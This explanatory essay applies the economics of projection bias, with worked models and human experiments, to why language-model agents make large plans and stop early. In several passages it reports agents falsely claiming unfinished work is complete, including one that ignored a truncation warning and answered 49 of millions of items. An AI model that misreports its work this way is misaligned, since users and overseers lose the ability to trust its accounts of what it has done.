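# Projection bias and plan abandonment in language-model agents

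## What is projection bias, and what would it mean for an AI agent's plan to be time-inconsistent?

Projection bias is the tendency to overestimate how closely one's future tastes or costs will resemble one's present ones. Behavioural economists use it to explain why hungry people buy too much food and why rested workers plan longer days than they will manage. Language-model agents, programs that pursue long tasks with little or no human help, also make large plans and leave them unfinished, and projection bias might explain why.

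*Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (Kaufmann, 2021) describes a student, Anna, who has an exam tomorrow. At the start of the day she plans to study for six hours. After two hours she plans to study for a total of four, and after three she stops. Nothing about the exam has changed.

Suppose a coding agent receives a one-sentence request for a program for making video games. It writes a specification with sixteen features, builds five of them, reports that the program is finished and stops. The specification comes from an engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The early stop is invented, and in the actual run the agents built a working application, but agents do stop in this way. VentureBeat, reporting on earlier work at Anthropic, describes agents that build some features, notice the progress and declare the job done. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) records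 a more extreme run, in which an agent with a multi-stage research task sketched a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and ended after about 65 seconds without writing any experiment code.

Anna and the coding agent both make a large plan and stop well short of completing it. This similarity is a reason to ask whether the same bias explains both, but it is weak evidence that it does. Anna stops because studying has become more unpleasant than she expected. An agent might stop because it misread the task, or because training gave it a habit of handing in work early. Neither of those involves mispredicting how hard the later work will feel or how many resources it will take.

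### A forecast that leans on the present

The standard definition comes from the economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). People with projection bias correctly predict the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. One of the paper's examples is shopping on an empty stomach, which several studies have found makes people buy too much. The shopper is buying food for later in the week, when she will often be full. She knows that a meal will make her want food less, but she underestimates how much less, so she chooses as if she will still be hungry.

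The formula for this is a weighted average:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

Here u(c, s) is the actual utility, or satisfaction, that a person gets from consuming c in state s. The state can be hunger, tiredness, addiction or anything else that alters her tastes. Her current state is s′, and her future state will be s. The left-hand side is her current prediction of the utility she will get from c in that future state. The weight α measures the strength of the bias. At α = 0 her prediction is accurate, and at α = 1 she assumes that her tastes will be the same as they are now.

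Suppose a frozen pizza is worth 10 to the shopper when she is hungry and 2 when she is full. She is hungry now and is buying it for an evening when she will be full. With α = 0.5, she predicts a value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. If the pizza costs the equivalent of 4, she buys it and later regrets it. The bias can also make her undervalue the pizza. If she shops when full for an evening when she will be hungry, she again predicts 6, but the true value will be 10. At a price of 8, she doesn't buy a pizza that she would have been glad to have.

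Both errors appear in a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Loewenstein and colleagues use as evidence. Office workers chose between healthy and unhealthy snacks for delivery a week later. They chose either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, and the snacks were also delivered at one of those two times. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack.

| | Hungry at delivery | Full at delivery |
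|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

In two of the cells, the present and future states match, so those cells (78% and 26%) can be taken as people's true preferences when hungry and when full. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full should then have picked the unhealthy snack 26% of the time, but they picked it 42% of the time. Full people choosing for a time when they would be hungry should have picked it 78% of the time, but they picked it only 56% of the time. Both groups adjusted for their future state, but not by enough.

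The authors treat their formula as a simplification. It uses one α for every kind of state, which implies that a person is equally bad at predicting thirst and cocaine addiction. It also rules out someone who predicts hunger well when full but predicts fullness badly when hungry. The authors assume that people foresee their future state but misjudge its effect on their tastes, though they note that it would make little difference if people misjudged the state itself. An experimenter can therefore look for forecasts that shift with the present state without first determining which mistake causes the shift.

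To apply the formula to work, we replace tastes with the marginal cost of work, meaning how unpleasant one more unit of it would be. For Anna, that unit is the next hour of study. It becomes more unpleasant as she tires, and when she is rested she underestimates the increase.

### What makes a plan time-inconsistent

A time-inconsistent plan is one that its maker later departs from in a predictable direction, though nothing unforeseeable has happened. Projection bias produces such plans because a planner adds up predicted utilities over all the periods ahead, and every one of those predictions leans on the state she is in at the time. In the notation of Loewenstein and colleagues, a person at time t chooses the plan that maximises

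Ũₜ = Σ δ^(τ−t) · ũ(c_τ, s_τ | sₜ)

where the sum runs over the periods τ from now to the end and δ is an ordinary discount factor. The present state sₜ sits inside every term. An hour later a different present state has replaced it in every term, and the plan that had the highest total may no longer have it. One of the paper's examples is a stressed undergraduate who starts smoking with the intention of quitting at graduation and then, once addicted, carries on. The facts about cigarettes were the same throughout.

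Abandoning a plan can also be a sensible response to new information. If Anna hears at noon that the exam will cover only half the syllabus, she is right to cut her studying. An agent is likewise right to revise its plan if it discovers halfway through that a software library it was relying on does not exist. In a single case it can be hard to tell such a revision from an inconsistency, because getting tired also feels like learning something new. The difference becomes clear over many cases. Revisions that respond to real surprises go up as well as down, and for a good forecaster they average out to zero. Anna's revisions are predictable, and someone who had watched her through twenty study days could reliably predict that she would study less than she planned.

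Projection bias also differs from a change of goals. Anna might decide that she no longer cares about the course, or a user might tell the agent to build something else. When Anna merely gets tired, the function u, which links each state to how she feels in it, stays the same, although in everyday speech her tastes have changed because she likes studying less at three o'clock than she did at noon. Her preferences are stable in that sense, and only her forecast of them is wrong. Present bias, by contrast, gives extra weight to whatever happens now and would upset a plan even if every forecast were perfect. The planning fallacy does involve bad forecasts, but they are too low whatever state the forecaster is in.

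The model also assumes that people do not notice the error as they make it. At the start of the day, Anna believes in her six hours. Loewenstein and colleagues allow that someone might know she is generally prone to the error and still misjudge on the day. People who make a rule of never shopping hungry have this general knowledge.

### How an agent works and where it keeps its plan

A language model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens, and providers charge by the token. An agent is a language model working in a loop, where it chooses an action, calls a tool to carry it out, reads the result and chooses again. VentureBeat describes a coding agent's loop as reading files, running commands, editing code and checking whether the task is done. A run is one pass through a task, from the instruction until the agent stops.

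At each step the model works from its context, the text it can read at that moment. This includes the instruction, the agent's earlier messages and whatever its tools have returned. The context window limits how long this text can be. The model itself normally stays the same during a run, but the context, the files on the computer and the remaining budget change between the tenth step and the thousandth. If an agent has anything like Anna's changing state, it must be in these.

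The harness is the software around the model. It runs the loop, manages memory, enforces limits and controls what happens when the context fills up. Anthropic describes two methods for handling a full context. In compaction, the harness summarises the earlier part of the conversation, and the same session continues with a shorter history. In a context reset, the harness clears the context and starts a fresh session, which continues the work from a handoff note. A long task therefore doesn't always mean a full context. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, makes the more general point that the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can attend to and the persistence of its memory can vary independently.

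A run's budget is the tokens, time, money or tool calls it may use. The harness usually ends the run when the budget runs out. An early stop happens when the agent ends the run with budget remaining. Some harnesses don't let the agent alone decide when to stop. With the `/goal` command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a separate small model checks after every turn whether the user's condition holds. If it doesn't, another turn starts, according to Anthropic's documentation. So whether a run ends early depends on the harness as well as the agent's model.

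An agent's plan is usually just text. *Waypoint* (2026) asked people how they plan with coding agents and found that the most common form of plan was a single Markdown file (a plain-text document with simple formatting) that they refined in chat. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plan files in open-source projects most often contained implementation steps, files and locations, and testing. On very long jobs, the agent returns to such files repeatedly. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends one file for the project brief, which stays in the context, and another for progress, which the agent reads in each new session before writing any code.

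This makes an agent's plan different from Anna's. Anna chooses six hours by weighing what the studying will bring her against the effort she expects it to take, so her plan is also a forecast of what she will do. In Anthropic's run, one agent wrote a specification with sixteen features and another built the program. The developer had told the planning agent to be ambitious about scope, so the list need not be a forecast. If the builder finishes only five features, nobody has necessarily misjudged the effort the other eleven would take. A written plan also stays the same, while Anna's shrinks in her head as she tires. An agent that rereads its file late in a run sees the same sixteen features alongside a long history of work.

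An agent's plan is time-inconsistent in the economists' sense only if the agent at first intended to finish the list, meaning it would have said so or acted on it, and later settled for less without any real surprise, in a direction an observer could have predicted. A long list and a short product are not enough to show this. Even if the plan meets these conditions, projection bias may not be the cause.

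### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that agents "plan too much and give up" may mean that agents underestimate at the outset what a task will require, that they stop with work undone, or that their present state distorts their forecasts. Only the last is projection bias, and an agent could do any one without the others.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents predict an upper and a lower bound on the remaining budget at each step of a task. The correlation between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget was about 0.35, so stronger agents were not reliably better at this. Even after extra training on this skill, the agents' intervals contained the true figure at most 47% of the time. Poor forecasts do not by themselves make an agent stop, because an agent that guesses too low can carry on and use more of its budget than it predicted.

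Early stops are easier to observe, since they need only a log of how each run ended. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with time budgets of two to twelve hours. The agent chose to stop in 65.6% of them, at a median of 32% of the budget. This doesn't show how much effort the agents expected the remaining work to take. In 86.7% of the stops, the agent claimed that the work was complete, and an agent that believes this is mistaken about the work it has already done.

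*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes an agent that stopped early for an entirely different reason. The agent, running Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, opened an input file, and the tool returned only the beginning, with a warning that the output had been cut short. The agent ignored the warning, concluded that the file held 49 items when it held millions, answered those 49 and marked the task complete. It had used about 50,000 of its 5 million tokens. Its behavior looks like an extreme form of Anna's, but tiredness or its equivalent played no part in it.

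An agent may also leave work undone because it is unable to do it. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents long proposals for changes to large software systems, and the best agent completed 26.3% of the sections that called for implementation. The paper attributes the largest failures to agents not finding all the places in the code that needed changing.

The case closest to Anna's is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 in model credits to answer the question of an unpublished paper. In the two main runs, the agents dropped their most ambitious research targets within the first ten hours and finished with more than half the credits unspent. They had also run experiments on small or synthetic datasets and taken the results as evidence against their own hypotheses. They may therefore have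 revised their plans in response to new information, which they judged badly, even though the change looks like fatigue.

To show projection bias, an experimenter would have to vary the agent's state while holding the task and the information fixed. For instance, the experimenter could ask the same agent to forecast the same remaining work, once with a nearly empty context and once with a context nearly full of material irrelevant to the estimate. In a well-known observation, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, began wrapping up work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a behaviour the company calls "context anxiety", and that its successor Opus 4.5 largely did not. This shows that the state of the run affects when the agent stops, but it doesn't establish projection bias, because the cause could be a distorted forecast, a wrong belief about where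 the limit lies, or a trained habit that involves no forecast.

The formula makes one prediction that would help distinguish projection bias from simple underestimation. An agent that simply underestimates how hard work will be will do so at any point in a run, while an agent with projection bias will underestimate it early on, when work is easy for it, and overestimate it late in the run if asked about work it will do after a reset has made things easy again.

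## How does projection bias make a worker plan too much and then quit?

In Kaufmann's model, D(e) is the total cost, in effort and boredom, of working e hours in one session, and its slope D′(e) is the marginal cost after e hours. A worker who has done s hours so far predicts that her marginal cost at a later hour e will be

D̃′(e | s) = (1 − α) · D′(e) + α · D′(s)

At α = 0.5 her prediction is exactly halfway between the true future value and what she feels now.

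The model needs two more assumptions to predict behaviour from this forecast. First, the worker judges the reward correctly, since money does not become less useful as she tires. Second, her earlier plan does not bind her. At each moment she compares stopping now with every way of carrying on, and she stops as soon as none looks better than stopping.

### Why Anna's plan shrinks

Anna, the student with an exam tomorrow, has the cost function D(e) = e²/2, so her marginal cost after e hours is e. The work is barely unpleasant at first and becomes one unit more unpleasant with every hour. Each hour of study brings a benefit of 3. Someone who forecast accurately would plan to study for three hours, until the marginal cost reached 3.

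Anna's α is 0.5. After s hours of study she plans to stop at the hour e where the predicted marginal cost equals the benefit:

(e + s) / 2 = 3, so e = 6 − s

This gives her a planned total of six hours at the start and four after two hours of work. After three hours the planned total is three, so she stops. Each hour of work cuts the planned total by an hour, so the time she thinks she has left falls by two hours.

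A stronger bias makes the morning plan longer. She would plan three hours and twenty minutes with α = 0.1 and twelve hours with α = 0.75, but in both cases she would stop after three hours, which is the optimal amount. She mispredicts only the unpleasantness of later hours. She feels the present unpleasantness directly, and setting e equal to s in the formula gives D′(s) for any α. She therefore weighs the true unpleasantness of continuing against its true benefit each time she decides whether to go on. Kaufmann proves the same result for any α below 1, provided that each additional hour is more unpleasant than the last and the benefit per hour is constant or declining.

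Anna's overlarge plan does no harm unless something else depends on it, such as a promise she makes in the morning to work six hours on a joint project with a friend. Six hours would bring her a benefit of 18 at a cost of 18, while three hours would bring a benefit of 9 at a cost of 4.5. If she kept the promise, she would lose the day's whole net gain of 4.5.

Anna completes half of her plan, which is the right amount of work. A large gap between plan and result therefore doesn't by itself show that someone stopped too early, because they may have planned too much.

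### Tasks that pay only if finished

The bias does more damage when the reward comes all at once. Kaufmann's example is Alice, a high-school student with a college application due tonight. It will take six hours and is worth nothing to her unless she completes it. She has the same α and cost function as Anna, so the true cost of the application is 6²/2 = 18.

After s hours, Alice's estimate of the cost of finishing has two parts. One is half of the true remaining cost. The other is half of what the remaining hours would cost if each of them were as unpleasant as the present moment:

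½ · (18 − s²/2) + ½ · s · (6 − s) = 9 + 3s − 0.75s²

| Hours done | Perceived cost of finishing | True cost of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 | 11.25 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 11.25 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.25 | 5.5 |

The effort Alice needs to finish falls as she works, but her estimate of it rises for the first two hours. Each early hour of work removes very little of the remaining effort, because those hours are the easy ones, and it makes her more tired, which raises her estimate for all the hours still to come. Later, she has fewer hours left to re-estimate, and each one she completes removes more effort.

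Her behavior depends on the reward. If it is below 9, she never starts. Between 9 and 12, the application looks worthwhile when she is rested, but the perceived effort exceeds the reward within two hours and she quits. Between 12 and 18, the perceived effort never reaches the reward, so she finishes an application that was not worth doing. Above 18, she finishes and the application is worth the effort.

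Take a reward of 11. Alice begins, and after about 0.85 hours, or 51 minutes, the perceived cost of finishing reaches 11 and she gives up. (Kaufmann's preprint uses a reward of 12 and prints 13 as the perceived cost after two hours. The preprint's own formula gives 12, which would leave Alice exactly indifferent. Since the model assumes that an indifferent worker keeps working, she would then finish.)

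Alice has wasted 51 minutes, but she is right to quit. Her effort so far has left her 0.36 worse off, while finishing would have left her 7 worse off overall, so binding herself at the start to complete the application would have hurt her. When she quits, she still underestimates the effort ahead, putting it at 11 when it is really 17.6. In any single session where the work keeps getting harder, the remaining hours are all harder than the present one, so her estimate is always too low and she never abandons a task that is worth finishing.

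In this respect Alice differs from a procrastinator. Present bias can also lead people to abandon tasks, as *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) shows in a model of naive planners moving through a network of tasks. A procrastinator with no deadline puts off a worthwhile project because she expects to do it later, and a commitment would help her do it. Alice quits because she has discovered some of the effort her project required all along, and a commitment would hold her to work that isn't worth that effort.

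With a reward of 15, Alice makes the opposite mistake. She works straight through at a total cost of 18 and ends up 3 worse off than if she had never started. After about two and a half hours, the true cost of finishing has fallen below 15, so completing the application is the sensible choice from then on. Her mistake was to start, and then to continue through the early hours when stopping would still have been better.

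The same calculation works for a task of any length E and any strength of bias. With this cost function, the perceived cost of finishing is highest at

s = αE / (1 + α)

where it equals the true total cost divided by 1 + α. Alice quits before this point or not at all. Since α is at most 1, the point can never lie beyond the middle of the task, so quitting always happens in the first half. A worker with α = 0.1 who quits will do so within the first eleventh.

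The formula also implies that the range of rewards that leads to quitting is α times as wide as the range that leads to finishing a task not worth doing. For Alice, the widths are 3 and 6. When the bias is weak, she completes nearly all the tasks that she starts but should have turned down. Evidence drawn only from abandoned tasks would miss most of these errors.

The first-half rule depends on the marginal disutility of work rising linearly with the hours worked. If it rose with the cube of the hours, a worker with α = 0.5 could get up to 60% of the way through before quitting. Quitting is less common when marginal disutility is already high at the start. If Alice's started at 1 instead of 0 and rose at the same rate, she could start and abandon only tasks longer than two hours. Kaufmann proves more generally that each disutility function has a threshold length below which the worker finishes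 every task she starts. For any task above that length, some reward will make her start and then quit. If the first minute of work has no disutility, the threshold is zero, so she could abandon a task of any length.

Few real rewards are strictly all or nothing, but the result also covers rewards that come mostly near the end. Kaufmann mentions promotions and exam grades, where a little extra effort hardly changes the chance of success until a person is near the threshold.

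### Too much time on the first subtask

Planning too much is a forecasting error. A worker with at least two tasks can also misallocate her time between them. In Kaufmann's example, Elaine has an economics problem set due at 3 p.m. and a mathematics problem set due at 8 p.m., and she does the economics first.

Suppose the marginal benefit after e hours on either problem set is 6 − e, so each becomes less rewarding as she works on it. Tiredness carries over from one set to the other, so her marginal cost equals the total number of hours she has worked that day. The best division is two hours on each, where the marginal benefit of either set and the marginal cost are both 4.

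With α = 0.5, Elaine begins the day planning to spend three hours on economics and three on mathematics. As she tires, she revises both figures downward, and she leaves the economics after 2.4 hours, when she thinks she has done half of the day's work. She expects to spend another 2.4 hours on the mathematics and predicts that her marginal cost will by then be 3.6, halfway between the current 2.4 and the true 4.8. The marginal benefit of more economics has also fallen to 3.6, so she switches. The mathematics is more tiring than she expected, and she stops after 1.8 hours of it.

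| | Economics | Mathematics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan at the start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Plan at the switch | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Actual hours | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Best division | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Elaine does less economics than she planned, but still too much of it. An observer who compared her day only with her morning plan would conclude that she had neglected both subjects, and would need to know how much each piece of work was worth to see the misallocation. After she switches to mathematics, she stops at a good time, given the hours she has already spent. Her mistake was switching at the wrong time, because she relied on a forecast of the afternoon.

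Elaine loses little in this case, with a net benefit of 11.88 against a best possible 12. The loss grows if the later task matters more. If the marginal benefit of the mathematics started at 12 rather than 6, she should skip the economics and spend six hours on the mathematics, but she would spend 1.2 hours on the economics and 5.4 on the mathematics. Kaufmann describes this pattern as putting urgent but unimportant work ahead of important work that can wait.

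The result can also occur within a single project. A student who reads the lecture notes before starting the exercises will read for too long and then run out of energy for the exercises. This requires that she do each part in one block, for instance because switching back and forth takes extra effort.

### Several days of starting and stopping

After a night's rest, the worker's marginal cost is low again and her forecast is optimistic again. In Kaufmann's example, a student named Beth has an economics exam in 100 days. If she only attends the lectures, she will get a B. An A is worth 1,250 more to her and requires 500 hours of study, or five a day. With the same cost function as before, a five-hour day costs 12.5, so the whole project costs 1,250. A student who forecast accurately would be indifferent between the two grades.

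On the first morning Beth, whose α is also 0.5, thinks that a five-hour day will have a disutility of 6.25 and the whole project 625. After she has studied for two and a half hours, her estimate for each of the coming days has risen to the true value of 12.5. Soon afterwards she decides that the A is not worth it and stops, thinking she has given up for good. The next morning she is rested, the A seems worth the effort again, and she starts studying again.

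Alice, working in a single session, could only underestimate the effort of finishing, but Beth can also overestimate it because most of her remaining work lies on other days, each of which will begin with easy hours. Once she has studied for more than two and a half hours, her next hour is harder than the average hour of a five-hour day, and she projects her current tiredness onto the mornings of those future days.

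Each short day also leaves more work for the remaining days. Whether Beth eventually catches up or gives up depends on the value of the A. Kaufmann proves that any all-or-nothing task of this kind has four ranges of reward. He uses a version of the model in which time before the deadline is continuous. With Beth's numbers, its equations give the following ranges.

| Extra value of an A | What Beth does |
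|---|---|
| Below 625 | Never starts |
| 625 to 1,250 | Studies for part of each day, then gives up for good |
| 1,250 to 1,875 | Studies too little at first, then catches up and gets the A |
| Above 1,875 | Studies five hours a day throughout |

A larger reward can make her worse off. If the A is worth 1,000, she studies for about 53 hours over the first 50 days, then drops the project. By then she would need to study almost nine hours a day to get the A, which seems like too much effort for the reward even when she is rested. If the A is worth 1,200, she keeps restarting for about 80 days and studies for about 187 hours. She gets a B in both cases. With the larger reward, she studies longer each day and on more days, but the reward is still too small to get her to finish. The wasted effort is equivalent to losing about 32 units of reward in the first case and about 230 in the second.

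At 1,500 she gets the A, although she falls behind for the first 29 days. She studies about 124 hours in that time, when an even pace would have required 146, and from then on she studies 5.3 hours a day. Kaufmann's published version (2022) describes both outcomes: people waste effort on tasks they never complete, or they complete them after "working inefficiently little early on".

Commitment hurts a worker with projection bias within one session, but it can help her over many sessions. If the A is worth 1,000, forcing Beth to study five hours a day would leave her 250 worse off, far more than the 32 she loses by starting and stopping. If the A is worth 1,200, she would lose only 50 if forced to finish, compared with 230 through her own repeated attempts. It would be best never to start, but a binding plan to finish would still be better than what she does when left free.

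The example becomes unrealistic near the threshold. By the time Beth gives up on an A worth 1,200, she would need to study about fifteen hours a day, and on waking she has been willing to consider nearly that much. The cost function keeps rising smoothly, with no limit on how many hours fit in a day. The prediction that a larger reward leads to more waste is more believable than the exact number of hours.

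Even a weak bias can lead to a large loss, though over a narrower range of rewards. With α = 0.1, Beth would start and later give up only if the A were worth between 1,125 and 1,250. Whatever the strength of her bias, she does almost all of the work before giving up when the reward is close to the upper end of the range. Oren and Sklar (2022), in *Planning on an Empty Stomach*, study a more general problem in which a planner with projection bias moves through a network of states. They show that her loss can be arbitrarily large and that a planner with a strong bias sometimes does better than one with a weaker bias. The size of α therefore can't be reliably inferred from the size of a loss.

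Beth's tasks all have an optional reward. In another of Kaufmann's examples, the work is compulsory, and the benefit of doing more today is having less to do tomorrow. Betsy has to complete an assignment over three days that would take her 18 hours at today's pace. She will learn shortcuts in tomorrow's lectures and at office hours the day after, each time becoming one and a half times as productive as the day before.

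Betsy should do about 2.2 hours on the first day, but she does 1.5. Putting off an hour of work will save her twenty minutes, and when she is tired she overestimates how unpleasant those twenty minutes would be. At the end of the first day she plans three hours for the second, but she does only 2.75 and leaves 5.5 for the last day. She works longer on the second day than on the first, so she is more tired when she decides to stop, and she postpones more than she intended. Her plan was closer to the optimum than what she did, so sticking to it would have helped. If productivity falls from day to day instead, she again does less than she planned the evening before, but this brings her closer to the optimum. So when people predictably do less than they planned, they may move either away from the optimum or towards it.

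### What the results depend on

The strongest assumption is that workers are naive about their own bias. Beth repeats the same cycle for weeks, believing each morning that today will be different. Kaufmann regards the complete absence of learning as a limitation, and notes that people often realise they keep falling short of their plans but don't know why. Someone who realised this would make fewer and smaller changes to her plans.

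Some evidence suggests that experience helps only a little. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants made offers for an object on behalf of buyers. The participants underestimated how attached the owners had become to the object, so their first offers were too low. Over five rounds with feedback, they learned to offer more. When the experimenters replaced the object with another of similar value, their offers started too low again. They had learned the right price for one object without learning to predict attachment. Similarly, a student might learn how long she can study economics but still misjudge how long she can work on her thesis. Kaufmann also cites a more encouraging experiment on present bias, in which people made less optimistic predictions about their own behaviour after seeing how earlier predictions had turned out.

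The worker must also know the reward and the amount of work from the start, or she might quit because of new information. Kaufmann raises a related point about students who finish their theses later than they predicted. The usual explanation is that they underestimate how many hours a thesis takes. They may instead estimate the hours correctly but overestimate how many they will work each day. Both mistakes would cause the same delay, so only a record of expected and actual hours could distinguish them.

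Projection bias leads to overplanning and quitting only if marginal cost rises during the session. If work became easier as Alice went on, the bias would make her too pessimistic at the start. For example, if her marginal cost fell steadily from 6 to 0 over the six hours, the true cost of the application would still be 18, but a rested Alice would estimate it at 27 and turn down a reward of 20 that was worth having. She would have no overambitious plan to abandon. This is the assumption that matters most for language-model agents. If an agent's marginal cost stays constant, it has nothing to mispredict, and Kaufmann's model would not explain why it leaves work unfinished, however often it does so.

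Finally, Alice can only work at full effort or stop for good in the model, with no breaks or changes of pace within a session. Allowing breaks can reverse the result about quitting. If she could recover completely after three hours and then work the other three, her total disutility would be 4.5 + 4.5 = 9. With a reward of 11, the application would be worth finishing, and quitting for good after 51 minutes would be a mistake.

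## Do people at work show this bias, and how is it told apart from its rivals?

Kaufmann's model shows what a worker with projection bias would do. To test whether real workers have the bias, economists have paid people to do dull tasks and asked them, when rested or tired, how much more they would do. The results suggest a moderate bias, but there are few experiments, and most of their results could have other explanations.

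### Choosing future work before and after a bout of tasks

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 participants for seven weeks. They chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Participants signed up for 4–12% fewer tasks when they chose just after doing a batch of tasks than when they chose just before.

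Being tired when she chooses shouldn't affect how much work a participant picks for a later date, because she will have recovered by then. Projection bias predicts that she will choose less work when tired. The participants also had weeks of practice, so they were unlikely to be discovering each time how dull transcription is.

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) report in *Failures in Forecasting* that Augenblick and Rabin's data imply an α between 0.27 and 0.53. This range is compatible with a difference of only 4–12% because α is roughly the ratio of two changes. If a batch of tasks made people want to do 20% less work right away and sign up for 8% less work next week, α would be roughly 8/20, or 0.4. The α of 0.5 in Kaufmann's examples is near the top of the range. The estimates are imprecise because they rely on strong assumptions about how quickly effort becomes more unpleasant.

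The same participants also showed present bias. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was on any future date. Augenblick and Rabin estimate that they gave future costs and benefits 83% of the weight of present ones, and that they foresaw at most 24% of this bias. Someone with both biases will do less work than she planned, and researchers cannot tell from the size of the shortfall alone how much each bias contributed.

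### Predicting how tired people will behave

Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch asked whether people also project their tiredness onto others. They recruited 1,566 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In each round of the task, workers counted how often a symbol appeared in a grid of 150 characters, which took about 75 seconds. Roughly 300 workers did five rounds and another 300 did twenty, and each then stated how many more rounds they would do for a bonus. The rested workers, who had done five rounds, were willing to do 10.6 more per dollar, compared with 6.8 for the tired workers who had done twenty.

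Rested workers were offered a $2 bonus and tired workers $3, which exaggerates this gap because each extra round is more unpleasant than the last. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch calculate that workers would have agreed to about 26 rounds for $3 if total unpleasantness were quadratic in the number of rounds and tiredness had no effect. Tired workers agreed to about 20, so they seem to have been less willing to work.

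Another 666 people did the same task and guessed the workers' average answers, earning 50 cents for each guess within five rounds of the truth. The table gives their guesses in rounds per dollar. The last row averages the guesses of all tired predictors about tired workers, and the other rows use only each predictor's first guess.

| Predictor | Guessing about | Average guess | True value | Error |
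|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Rested workers | 10.8 | 10.6 | +2% |
| Rested | Tired workers | 10.2 | 6.8 | +50% |
| Tired | Rested workers | 8.4 | 10.6 | −21% |
| Tired | Tired workers | 6.7 | 6.8 | −2% |

People guessed well about workers in their own state but badly about workers in the other. The rested predictors' 50% error overstates the bias, because they had not yet done twenty rounds and may not have known how tedious the task gets. Tired predictors had experienced both states, so their 21% error is a better measure. If projection also distorts rested predictors' guesses by 21%, it accounts for about 1.4 of the 3.4 rounds by which they were wrong, and ignorance of the task accounts for the other 2.

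One group guessed about rested workers twice, once after five rounds and again after twenty. Their first guesses were accurate on average, but once tired, they lowered their guesses by about four rounds. The number of guesses close enough to earn the bonus fell by about 26%. Ordinary learning doesn't easily explain why they became less accurate with more experience. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch think the result could be partly due to information projection, in which the predictors mistakenly assumed that rested workers already knew how tedious the task would become.

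Another group did not fit the pattern. These people first guessed about tired workers while rested. When they later guessed about rested workers while tired, their average guess was 11.2, slightly above the true value. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch suspect that the group's high first guesses pulled up the later ones. That is plausible, but it means the bias was visible only when people answered the questions in certain orders.

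Present bias is an unlikely explanation for these errors, because the predictors were not deciding whether to do the extra work themselves. People also seem to recognise present bias more easily in others, since participants in experiments by the economist Fedyk expected it in other people but showed almost no awareness of their own.

### Predicting one's own tiredness

Kaufmann's model describes people who mispredict their own future effort. To test whether people do this, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch asked 298 workers who had done five rounds of work to predict how many extra rounds they would agree to do for $3 once they had finished twenty. The workers predicted 22.1 on average but later agreed to 17.0, an overestimate of 30%. Ninety-three overestimated by enough to lose a bonus for accuracy, and 23 underestimated by that much.

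This is the same error that Anna makes in the morning, but projection bias may not explain all of the 30%. The workers had not yet been tired when they made their predictions, so part of their error could again be ignorance of the task. If ignorance and projection contributed in the same proportions as in the guesses about other people, projection would account for about 13 of the 30 percentage points. The accuracy bonus, however, lowered the figure by giving workers a reason to stick to their predictions.

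The 30% gap also depends on which workers the predictions are compared with. Tired workers who had made no prediction agreed to 20.4 rounds for the same bonus. The predicted 22.1 rounds is only 8% higher, a difference about as large as its standard error. Making a prediction seems to have reduced people's later willingness to work, though the experiment wasn't designed to explain why. Much of the 30% gap may therefore come from that reduction rather than from overoptimistic predictions.

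*Why Don't You Try Harder?* (Batmanov, 2021), a master's thesis that Kaufmann supervised, reports a smaller study with the same problem, since its participants were also still learning what the work was like. After three counting tasks, 115 online participants predicted how many tasks they would be willing to do, and after fifteen they made the actual choice. For a bonus of £5, their predictions were 2.65 tasks too high on average.

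### Why a shrinking plan does not prove bias

A good forecaster's revisions average out to zero because her forecast already includes everything she knows. If she expected to lower it later, she would lower it now. Upward and downward revisions need not be equally common, since a few large ones can offset many small ones in the other direction.

Suppose a student is about to open a practice paper. There is an 80% chance that it is short and will take four hours, and a 20% chance that it is long and will take nine. Her forecast is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5 hours. When she opens the paper, she will probably cut her plan by one hour, but she may have to extend it by four. The expected reduction (0.8 × 1) and the expected extension (0.2 × 4) are both 0.8 hours. Four out of five unbiased students in her position would therefore shorten their plans.

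This balance applies to forecasts of the average. If the student had reported the most likely time, four hours, her revisions would raise that estimate by an hour on average, even though she understood the odds perfectly. The balance also appears only over many independent surprises. If a hundred people try the same unfamiliar task and all find it duller than they had reason to expect, they will all cut their plans, but this counts as only one surprise.

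A forecaster can be biased even if her revisions average zero. Beth, the student in Kaufmann's model who starts and gives up again every day, becomes optimistic each morning and pessimistic each evening. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), also by Augenblick and Rabin, describes a test that would detect her bias. If an unbiased person puts the probability of finishing at p, the squared changes in that probability from then on should add up to no more than p(1 − p) on average. For someone who starts at 90%, that limit is 0.09. If she drops to 20% by evening, that change alone contributes 0.7² = 0.49. One such drop could be a response to rare bad news, but someone who repeats it every day is changing her mind more than the evidence can justify.

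### Holding the amount of work equal

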